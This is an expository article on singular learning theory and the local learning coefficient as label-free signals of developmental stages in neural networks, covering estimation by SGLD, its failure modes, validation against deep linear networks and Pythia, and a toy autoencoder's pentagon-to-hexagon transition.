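# Loss-landscape degeneracy and developmental stages as label-free signals of structure in neural networks

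## What a degenerate loss landscape is, and what a label-free signal would offer

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that studies models, including neural networks, whose parameters can change without changing their predictions. Since 2023, a group of researchers has used the theory's main quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), to track how structure develops inside networks during training. They can compute the LLC without first deciding what structure to look for.

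### Parameters, loss and degeneracy

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one gives zero. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. Training by stochastic gradient descent starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, using a batch of examples at each step to estimate roughly which direction lowers the loss. Researchers often save copies of the parameters during training, and studies of how networks develop depend on these checkpoints.

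The loss landscape is the graph of the loss as a function of all the network's parameters. With two parameters, it is a surface of hills and valleys over a plane, and each additional parameter adds another horizontal direction. In the simplest picture, training ends at the bottom of a bowl, where a small step in any direction raises the loss in proportion to the square of the step's length. Trained networks rarely fit this picture. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "degeneracy" to mean that some small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. The term also covers directions in which the loss rises more slowly than the square of the step's length.

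A network with one hidden unit shows how a loss landscape can be degenerate. The unit uses the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If *a* is the incoming weight and *b* the outgoing weight, the output for an input *x* is *b* · max(0, *ax*). Doubling a positive *a* and halving *b* doesn't change the output for any *x*. The (*a*, *b*) pairs (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1) all give the same function, as does every other pair of positive numbers whose product is 6. If that function is the best one available, the bottom of the landscape is a curve along which the loss is constant.

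Now suppose the right output is always zero. The unit makes no error whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, so the perfect solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. With inputs spread evenly around zero, the squared error is proportional to (*ab*)². A step of length *t* from the origin along the diagonal therefore raises the error in proportion to *t*⁴, which for small *t* is far less than the *t*² of a bowl. Geometers call the crossing point a singularity, and it is more degenerate than the other points on the two lines.

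### Singular models

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the predictions change at a nonzero rate in every parameter direction. The second condition holds exactly when the Fisher information matrix, which records those rates, is invertible. A model that fails either condition is singular, and the hidden unit above fails both.

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, proved that the same trade between incoming and outgoing weights affects every feedforward ReLU network with a hidden layer. As a result, the Fisher matrix is not invertible at any parameter setting where some hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias. Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who founded singular learning theory, attributes such degeneracy to hierarchical structure and hidden variables in general, so it is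 not limited to ReLU networks. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, also argues that because no parameter has a unique role, inspecting the parameters cannot show whether the network has learned what its designer intended.

Rescaling *a* and *b* is possible throughout training, whatever the network has learned, so only degeneracy beyond such built-in symmetries could reveal anything about learning. Murfet and colleagues looked for such degeneracy in a network of 21 parameters. They estimated the learning coefficient, a number that falls as degeneracy rises and that would equal 10.5 in a regular model of that size. For three target functions of growing complexity, built from three, four and five hidden units, the estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56. Counting the flat directions alone would have given 8 for the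 most complex target. The theory gives reason to expect the upward trend, because a simpler target leaves the weights more freedom. But the experiment only weakly supports it, because most of the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03, larger than the steps from one estimate to the next.

### Transformers and the induction circuit

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes all the tokens of a text through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. It usually also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Researchers often study attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs, because these are easier to analyze.

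The best-known structure in these models is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. For example, in the text A B C A B, a previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C now records that B came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the final B matches B against that information, attends to C, and raises the probability that C comes next. The circuit works on random strings, so it doesn't rely on memorised phrases. It contributes to in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in the same context to improve its predictions without any change to its weights.

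Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short window early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared in the same window. The overall loss curve showed only a bump. To test whether the heads were the cause, they ablated them, meaning they removed or replaced the heads' outputs to see how much the predictions depended on them. In small models, this greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLPs, the evidence was mainly correlational.

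Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that ablating a head only in the finished network shows the head is necessary at that checkpoint, but not whether its formation produced the ability. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training histories of language models, raised a related worry in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Switching off a neuron that interacts strongly with the rest of the network may do damage for reasons unrelated to the function under study. She also described neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look indispensable, but performance improves if researchers prevent them from developing.

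Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this by altering the architecture so that one layer could do the previous-token head's work by itself. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Few structures in neural networks have been through so many independent tests, so the induction circuit is a natural check for a new signal. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a minimal task with a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. Three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. All of this work, however, began from a circuit that researchers had already described.

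### What "label-free" means

A label-free signal is a measurement that requires the loss and the weights but no prior hypothesis about the network's internals, such as a list of features, concepts or mechanisms. The name can mislead, because the loss still depends on targets, such as the actual next tokens for a language model or the class names for an image classifier.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict some linguistic property from a model's internal representations. The researcher has to choose the property, such as whether a word is a noun, and supply labeled examples, so there will be no probe for a structure that nobody thought of.

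Sparse autoencoders come closer to being label-free. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a few active units at a time, and researchers treat each unit as a candidate feature. Nobody has to name the features beforehand, but the method assumes that structure takes the form of such features, and someone still has to work out what each one stands for. Barez and colleagues also report that feature directions keep drifting after their meaning has settled, which makes features harder to follow through training.

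Progress measures require the most prior knowledge. A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly while a mechanism forms, even if the behaviour it supports appears suddenly. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2022 on sparse parities, in which a network must learn whether a few particular bits of its input contain an odd number of ones. The standard example is now *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 is 2. Such networks show "grokking", meaning that they fit the training examples early but begin to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained networks and found that they add numbers by composing rotations around a circle. Knowing the algorithm,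 they could define measures of how much of it was present at each point in training. The mechanism grew gradually, well before test accuracy jumped, and a cleanup phase then removed the memorised solutions.

So a progress measure can detect a mechanism before it shows in the network's behaviour, but usually only if the researcher has already seen the finished mechanism. A label-free signal would not require that prior knowledge.

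The ordinary loss curve is label-free too, so any new signal has to improve on it. There is room to improve because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a network may acquire many separate abilities, each abruptly and at its own time, while the average loss falls smoothly. A flat stretch of the curve therefore does not show that the network has stopped changing. Two networks with the same loss can differ widely in degeneracy, so measuring it adds information. Barez and colleagues also cover another candidate, POLCA, which splits the loss into the losses on individual examples and groups the examples whose losses change together.

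### When, where and what

A label-free signal could help answer three questions: when something changed during training, where in the network it changed, and what the change was. Answering one does not guarantee an answer to the next. The questions correspond closely to the practical goals that *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) sets for using singular learning theory in AI safety.

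The question of *when* is the easiest to answer, because one number per checkpoint may be enough. In a comment on the proposal, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that it also has the most strategic value, because observers can usually extrapolate where behaviour is heading, but extrapolation fails at a sudden change. It is uncertain how much warning degeneracy could give. Daniel Murfet, one of the proposers, wrote that training and test performance lag behind the underlying transition, and that the learning coefficient had seemed to move earlier in a toy model. He did not know whether it moved early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. Three years later, Barez and colleagues judged the evidence to be largely retrospective, because researchers had matched changes in the LLC to known events after training, but nobody had yet used it to predict a transition.

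To find *where* a change happened, we have to measure part of the network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) computed the LLC for individual attention heads. But a change may not always have a specific location. In one controlled study that Barez and colleagues describe, many heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition. A signal could correctly date such a transition even though no single component changed abruptly.

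The hardest question is *what* a new structure does. Knowing when it formed and which weights it involves does not identify its function, and a rise in the LLC could accompany a harmful disposition as easily as a useful skill. In their transformer experiments, Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to find the boundaries between stages, then interpreted the stages using measurements designed for each setting. The 2023 proposal allowed for this division of labour, since its modest aim was to show evaluators and users of other interpretability tools when and where to look. Its ideal was for developers to prevent dangerous capabilities or misaligned values from forming, or to abort training when they detected the transition, which would also require knowing *what* was forming.

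### From Watanabe's theory to developmental interpretability

Watanabe's theory, set out in his 2009 book, concerns an idealised Bayesian learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameters, the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. In a regular model the posterior narrows steadily around the best parameters, but in a singular model it can jump from one region to another. This is because the posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. The free energy combines loss and degeneracy, and low loss counts for more as data accumulate. Watanabe calls the jump a phase transition and notes that it makes it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

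Murfet and colleagues brought these ideas to deep learning in 2020. They spend much of their paper warning against approximations that treat the loss around a trained network as bowl-shaped. They also list what was missing, including a way to estimate the learning coefficient of a large network and an account of how stochastic gradient descent relates to the posterior.

The 2023 proposal grew out of a meeting between specialists in singular learning theory and AI alignment researchers, and was partly motivated by the induction-head results. Its working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions that researchers could organise their study of the whole network around them. The proposal listed four ways this could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure accumulating gradually. They might be too frequent to sort, or so large that each one involved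 most of the network. Or the structures might form in transitions but still not add up to an understanding of the finished model.

Hoogland and colleagues also conjectured that most of the sudden changes people observe during training are phase transitions of the posterior. They conceded that one training run resembles a single particle, for which phase transitions are not defined in physics. They argued that Bayesian inference and gradient descent are linked because the same landscape shapes both, but at the time they had checked the details only in a toy model. In an otherwise favourable review, Vanessa Kosoy identified this link as a missing piece, along with an explanation of what sets neural network architectures apart from singular models in general.

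The idea of studying networks across training predates developmental interpretability, and the proposal for that programme credits Saphra with much the same basic idea. She advised taking whatever analysis one would run on a finished model and running it on several checkpoints too. This can be done with a probe or an ablation and doesn't require singular learning theory. Developmental interpretability in its original sense is narrower. It treats training as an approximation to Bayesian learning, takes its measurement tools from the theory of that idealised process, and applies them to real training runs. People have since used the term more loosely. Barez and colleagues instead divide the field by aim, using "developmental interpretability" for work that seeks to explain how models develop and "interpretability across time" for work that seeks to forecast and control that development.

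The narrower sense matters when weighing evidence. A researcher can date the induction circuit's formation by scoring every head for induction at every checkpoint, without measuring degeneracy. A sharp transition found this way doesn't support the LLC as a signal of structure. Support has to come from cases where measurements of the geometry, made without the head scores, identify the same moment or the same heads.

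## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) quantifies degeneracy using the volume of parameter space around a trained network that performs almost as well as the network itself. Let *w*₀ be a minimum of the loss, meaning that no nearby parameters do better, and draw a small ball around it. Consider the parameters in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at *w*₀. The volume of this region shrinks as ε does, and the LLC measures how fast. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) introduced the LLC by adapting a law that Watanabe had found for the whole parameter space to a single minimum.

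### The volume law

For small ε, the volume of the low-loss region follows

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, a positive rational number. The multiplicity *m* is a whole number, and when it equals 1 the logarithmic factor disappears. The constant *c* depends on how sharply the loss curves, among other things. The loss is the population loss, an average over the distribution that generates the data rather than over a training sample. The same parameters can therefore have different values of λ for different data distributions.

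If *m* is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. For larger *m*, it divides the volume by approximately 2^λ, and the approximation improves as ε shrinks. So λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a low-loss region when we halve an already small tolerance.

The simplest landscape is the round bowl *u*² + *v*². Its low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2, so a regular model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2.

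The loss (*u* + *v*)² depends only on the sum of the two parameters. The low-loss region is a strip along the line *u* = −*v*. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length doesn't depend on ε, so λ = 1/2.

The loss *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has no flat directions, but near the minimum it rises more slowly than a parabola along *w*₂ and *w*₃. The region where the loss is below ε extends to a distance of about ε^(1/2) along *w*₁ and ε^(1/4) along *w*₂ and *w*₃. Multiplying the three lengths gives a volume proportional to ε, so λ = 1, compared with 3/2 for a loss that is quadratic in all three directions.

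The loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ is zero along both axes. For a given *w*₁, it stays below ε as long as |*w*₂| < ε^(1/4)/√|*w*₁|. Adding up the widths of these intervals for *w*₁ between −1 and 1 gives an area of about 8ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Halving ε shrinks this region by only about 16%, compared with 50% for the disc.

The hidden unit whose correct output is always zero had an error proportional to (*ab*)². Its two lines of perfect solutions cross at the origin, and the low-loss area around that point is proportional to √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2 there. The other points on the lines also have λ = 1/2, but with *m* = 1, so the extra degeneracy of the crossing appears only in the multiplicity *m*.

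### What curvature misses

An older way to describe a minimum is by its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves, and its trace is the total curvature. Neither determines λ, as the examples show:

| Loss | λ | Hessian rank | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
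| *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (*ab*)² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The first two landscapes have the same Hessian trace, although one has a redundant parameter. The last two have no curvature at the origin, so the Hessian does not distinguish them.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the rank is at most 2λ. Half the rank is therefore a lower bound on the LLC. It omits the contribution of directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola. In the third example, half the rank is 1/2, and the two quartic directions contribute the rest of the LLC.

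Another problem is that the trace can differ between equivalent weight settings. Suppose the earlier hidden unit, whose best weights satisfy *ab* = 6, has the loss (*ab* − 6)². The trace at these weights is 2(*a*² + *b*²), which is 26 at (2, 3) but 74 at the equivalent setting (6, 1). The LLC is 1/2 at both.

Making a bowl steeper doesn't change λ either. The low-loss region of 10,000*u*² + *v*² is an ellipse with a hundredth of the disc's area, but its area is still proportional to ε. More generally, Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Such a change can alter the volume at a fixed tolerance, but near *w*₀ it multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed positive bounds, so it can't alter the exponent as ε goes to zero.

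The LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has one parameter *w* and outputs *w*⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − *w*⁸) times a random lookup table. λ is 1/16 when the lookup table is the right answer and 1/2 when the simple function is. The more complicated function has the lower coefficient because the model can represent it with much less precision in *w*. They suspect that real networks behave less arbitrarily, because their weights work more like the source code of a program, but they have not proved it.

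### From volumes to an estimate

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so the estimator instead averages the excess loss over parameters drawn at random near *w*₀. The probability of drawing a parameter is proportional to exp(−*nβ* × excess loss), where *n* and *β* are positive numbers. By the volume law, if *m* is 1, the amount of parameter space with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The average excess loss is then λ/(*nβ*), and multiplying it by *nβ* gives λ.

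Watanabe proved in 2013 that a global version of this recipe works for large datasets when *n* is the number of data points and *β* = 1/log *n*. The proof uses the free energy, in which λ is the coefficient of log *n*. Lau and colleagues turned the recipe into a local procedure in three steps.

The first is to define the localized posterior, the distribution from which to draw parameters. Its density at *w* is proportional to

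exp(−*nβL*(*w*) − (*γ*/2)‖*w* − *w*₀‖²)

where *L*(*w*) is the average loss on the sample. The inverse temperature *β* sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. The localization strength *γ* penalises distance from *w*₀, which takes the place of the hard boundary of the ball.

The second step is to draw from this distribution by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A chain starts at *w*₀ and repeatedly adds to the current *w* the change

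(*s*/2) · [*γ*(*w*₀ − *w*) − *nβ* · (gradient of the loss on a random batch)] + noise

where *s* is the step size and the noise is Gaussian, with variance *s* for every parameter. The gradient pushes the chain towards lower loss, the localization term pulls it back to *w*₀, and the noise makes it explore. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

Finally, we discard the early part of the chain, average the loss over the rest, and compute

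estimated λ = *nβ* · (average loss along the chain − loss at *w*₀)

With a million data points, *nβ* is about 72,000, so an average increase of 0.001 in the loss gives an estimate of 72. The estimate is low when disturbing the parameters hardly changes the loss.

### Step size, temperature and localization

The step size has the largest effect on accuracy in the experience of Lau and colleagues. If it is too small, the chain has not spread out by the time it ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or produce no valid number at all. They recommend borrowing a diagnostic from a related sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which computes a probability of accepting each step. An average of 0.9 to 0.95 is a good target, and a lower value means that the steps should be smaller. (Their appendix prints this adjustment the wrong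 way round.)

The inverse temperature *β* should cancel out, because it appears both in the distribution and in the factor in front. But Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, report that the estimates change with *β* and that nobody fully understands why. They also found the theoretical value, 1/log *n*, too small for stable estimates in large language models, which leaves no principled way to choose *β*. They therefore compared checkpoints of one model under identical settings, hypothesizing that *β* doesn't distort such comparisons.

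If the localization is too weak, the chain can wander away from *w*₀. If it is too strong, the pull towards *w*₀ drowns out the gradient, and the estimate says little about the landscape. A purely quadratic landscape shows this exactly. There a direction with curvature *h* adds not 1/2 to the estimate but

½ · *h* / (*h* + *γ*/(*nβ*))

so directions with a curvature far below *γ*/(*nβ*) hardly count. The estimate is then half of an older measure, MacKay's effective dimension, and it changes when the curvature changes. The invariance that sets λ apart from the Hessian therefore belongs to the exact coefficient, and an estimate has it only approximately.

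Lau and colleagues checked one case of invariance by rescaling two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network against each other by factors covering eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same within statistical error, but they had to set a separate step size for each layer by hand, using their knowledge of the rescaling.

### How chains fail

An SGLD chain on a degenerate landscape can diverge. For example, the loss *w*⁴ has slope 4*w*³, which grows much faster than the distance from the minimum. If noise carries the chain far enough out, the next gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, and each later step increases the distance again. Standard proofs that SGLD converges rule this out by assuming a limit on how fast the slope can grow.

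Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, showed that this limit fails for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and multiply their input by several matrices in turn. With *N* matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2*N*, so the standard assumptions hold only for a single matrix, where the landscape is not degenerate. Local sampling often works anyway, and they say that explaining why is an open theoretical problem.

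A chain can also stop too early. The loss along it first climbs from its value at *w*₀ and should then level off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift at the end can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient. More steps help, but they take a lot of compute for large models. Urdshals and colleagues ran chains of only 100 to 200 steps on language models, and one estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU.

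The third failure is escape to a better optimum. If the chain finds parameters with a lower loss than *w*₀, the average increase in loss can be negative, which makes the estimate negative too, although a true LLC is never negative. A negative estimate is a clear sign of escape, but a chain that escapes only partly gives a low positive estimate that looks like ordinary degeneracy. Smaller steps, shorter chains or stronger localization make escape less likely, but each can also keep the chain from exploring enough. A later section covers evidence from Pythia-1B that chains move too far.

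### Assumptions that fail in practice

The definition requires *w*₀ to be a minimum of the population loss. Researchers studying development mostly want to compare checkpoints from the middle of training, which usually aren't minima. A checkpoint that isn't a minimum strictly has no LLC, although the formula still returns a number.

The theory also requires that no equally good parameter near *w*₀ is more degenerate than *w*₀, and that the data points are independent. The tokens in a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues treat each full context window as a single data point. This is reasonable for pretraining, but not obviously so for later stages such as reinforcement learning. Watanabe's theorem also assumes a bounded region of parameters, but the localization term does not impose a strict boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that using this term gives the same coefficient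 under suitable conditions on *γ*.

For these reasons, researchers usually trust the ordering of the estimates more than their values. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the ordering on deep linear networks, where the true coefficients are known, by counting how many pairs of estimates were in the right order. Their two best samplers preserved the order over a wide range of step sizes, including steps too small to give accurate values.

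This supports the practice, but the test was easier than the usual application. The networks differed widely in depth and width, so many pairs must have had very different coefficients, whereas neighbouring checkpoints of one model may differ only slightly. The error also depends on the degeneracy. Plain SGLD gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate parameters but accurate at more typical ones, while the two adaptive samplers clearly overestimated at the typical ones. Both errors exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of parameters but preserve their order. The direction of a step in an LLC curve is therefore more informative than its height.

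### Checks against known answers

Deep linear networks are the main test case because Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. They can only compute linear functions, but different sets of weight matrices can have the same product, so their landscapes are highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues generated several hundred of these networks at random, with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across this range, both at known optimal parameters and at parameters found by training. The researchers tuned the sampler separately for each network size.

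Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a gap in this comparison, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the optimal parameters, and the coefficient at a randomly chosen optimum may be higher. They closed the gap by testing at two kinds of points whose coefficients they could calculate exactly. The "special" points are the most degenerate optima, and the "generic" points are more typical. Calculating the exact coefficient at a generic point takes so much computation that those tests stopped at about 10,000 parameters, while the tests at special points went up to 100 million.

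They compared five samplers. All of them could produce estimates that were right on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, which adjust the steps using past gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. They favoured the one based on RMSProp, a common training method, because it fails obviously when the steps are too large, whereas plain SGLD with badly chosen steps could return plausible but wrong values. The RMSProp version also gave consistent curves over training for individual attention heads of a four-layer transformer, and plain SGLD did not. In the small networks with generic points, however, two other samplers, which use momentum, did best overall.

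Deep linear networks cannot test an estimator on every kind of degeneracy. In these networks, λ is always half the number of independent constraints that define the set of optimal parameters near *w*₀. For other models, half that number is only an upper bound. For example, the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ has one such constraint almost everywhere along its axes, which would suggest that λ is 1/2, but λ at the origin is 1/4.

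Two papers from 2026 extend the cases in which the learning coefficient can be computed exactly or bounded. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the first algorithm that computes the coefficient exactly for any polynomial in two variables. They apply it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and find that adding layers can lower the coefficient. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds at singular points where an earlier formula didn't apply. The bounds match the known values for networks with one input, but can be too high for networks with more.

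Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, found that a singular point need not lower the coefficient λ. These singularities lie in the set of functions that a network can compute, not in its parameter space. In networks with polynomial activations, two branches of this set can cross, so that unrelated parameter settings give the same function. If the landscape around each of these settings is ordinary, λ has the same value as at a typical function, which is half the number of parameters left after subtracting the built-in symmetries. In one example, three families of parameters that no symmetry connects all give the same function, and λ still has its ordinary value of 4.

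The local learning coefficient (LLC) falls if the network's output becomes insensitive, to first order, to more directions in parameter space than usual. This happens at a cusp but not at a simple crossing. The LLC depends only on the immediate surroundings of one parameter setting, so it can't reveal that a distant setting computes the same function.

### Compressibility as an independent check

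No one knows the true LLC of a large language model, so tests at that scale must compare estimates with something else. Urdshals and colleagues chose compressibility because a network whose weights tolerate more disturbance should be easier to store in fewer bits.

They began with a theorem about code length. One way to transmit a dataset is to send a description of a model, then the data in a code based on the model's predictions. They proved that, for *n* data points, some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by λ log *n*, up to smaller terms, if the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

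The description is shorter when some parameters don't need to be precise. At a tolerance of 1/1024, specifying a point in the round bowl takes about 10 bits, ignoring constants. If one of the two parameters is free, it takes 5 bits, and for the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ it takes 2.5.

Practical compression often uses quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. The paper argues less formally that quantization needs about (λ/*d*) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. The argument assumes that a cell of the rounding grid fits inside the low-loss region whenever its volume is small enough, which is not always true. For example, if the loss is *u*² and a second parameter *v* does not affect it, uniform rounding at a loss tolerance of ε = 1/1024 needs about 5 bits per parameter, because it represents *v* as precisely as *u*, while the formula gives 2.5. The theory is better read as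 a reason to expect a correlation than as a prediction of how many bits a given method will need.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with public training checkpoints, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The measure for each checkpoint was the smallest number of rounding values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits explained at least 98% of the variance, but they excluded checkpoints outside those stretches. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

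The agreement was weaker for other kinds of compression. With factorization, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to use.

The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look. The formula predicts that the number of *bits* rises in proportion to λ, so the number of rounding values should rise exponentially, but the plots show the number of values itself. The LLC and the number of rounding values also both increase during training, and plots of the number of rounding values against the training step look much like those against the LLC. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the LLC predicts compressibility any better than the training step does.

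The absolute values are also implausible, as the authors acknowledge. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. For an LLC of 300 and 6.9 billion parameters, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The sampler settings probably explain part of this. The authors used *γ* = 300 and *nβ* = 30, so in a quadratic landscape any direction with a curvature well below 10 would add little to the estimate. With *nβ* = 30, an estimate of 150 means that the loss per token was on average 5 higher along the chain than at its start. For comparison, guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 per token. Disturbances this large are far from the limit of small tolerances in which λ is defined.

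Lau and colleagues separated the LLC from training time more clearly in an experiment with image classifiers. They trained ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 dataset with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, and compared the runs at equal numbers of steps. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished these networks.

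## How one solution replaces another in a toy autoencoder

The first detailed test of singular learning theory's predictions about structural change used a network with only 18 parameters. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated several of the network's possible solutions and predicted how much data a Bayesian learner would need to switch from one to another. They compared the prediction with samples from the posterior and examined how gradient descent behaved in the same loss landscape.

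### Six features in two dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller layer. The input is six numbers, called features, and the smaller layer has two dimensions. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, which works best if features rarely occur together. Chen and colleagues took the extreme case, where each input has exactly one nonzero feature, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

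The network gives each feature *i* an arrow *W*ᵢ in the plane. If feature *i* has the value *μ*, output *j* is

max(0, *μ* *W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)

where *b*ⱼ is a bias. Output *i* should equal *μ*, and the other five should be zero. Arrows at right angles or wider don't interfere, because their dot product is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles therefore reproduce four features perfectly but leave no room for the other two. With five arrows, neighbours are only 72 degrees apart, and with six, 60 degrees. Negative biases then suppress the interference, and longer arrows partly compensate for what the biases subtract from the correct output.

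The tips of the arrows form regular polygons, and Chen and colleagues proved that several of these polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. These are the values for three of them:

| Solution | Loss | λ | Half the squared length of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

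Most of the pentagon's loss comes from the sixth feature, which it does not represent. A positive bias of 1/12 reduces this loss a little by making the network output that feature's average value. The hexagon represents all six features, but each less accurately than the pentagon represents its five.

In these three cases, λ is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its negative bias can also vary somewhat without changing the loss. They account for three parameters, so λ falls to 7.

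### Free energy and the critical sample size

A Bayesian learner reweights a prior distribution over the parameters according to how well each setting predicts *n* data points. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of the weight it ends up with. Watanabe's formula for large *n* is

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + constant

where *L* is the lowest loss in the region, and λ and *m* are the exponent and multiplicity from the volume law. The first two terms follow from that law. The data multiply the weight of the best parameters by e^(−*nL*), and only parameters within about 1/*n* of the lowest loss keep a comparable weight. If *m* is 1, their volume is proportional to (1/*n*)^λ. The negative logarithm of the product is *nL* + λ log *n*, plus a constant.

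Because *n* grows faster than log *n*, the loss term eventually dominates. Compared with the pentagon, the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. If we drop the smaller terms, the two free energies are equal when

0.02055 *n* = 1.5 log *n*

which gives a critical sample size of about 445.

Chen and colleagues predicted about 600 instead, because they kept part of the constant. Their prior was a standard normal distribution, which penalises large parameters by half their squared length. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its penalty is 2.75 larger, which moves the predicted switch to *n* = 601. The switch is gradual. With these values, the formula gives odds of about 34 to 1 in favour of the pentagon at 400 data points and about 39 to 1 in favour of the hexagon at 800.

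To test this, they drew samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using ten datasets of each size. They classified each sample by how many arrows lay on the outer boundary and how many biases were positive. The posterior moved from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 data points. Below 400 points, the classification became unreliable.

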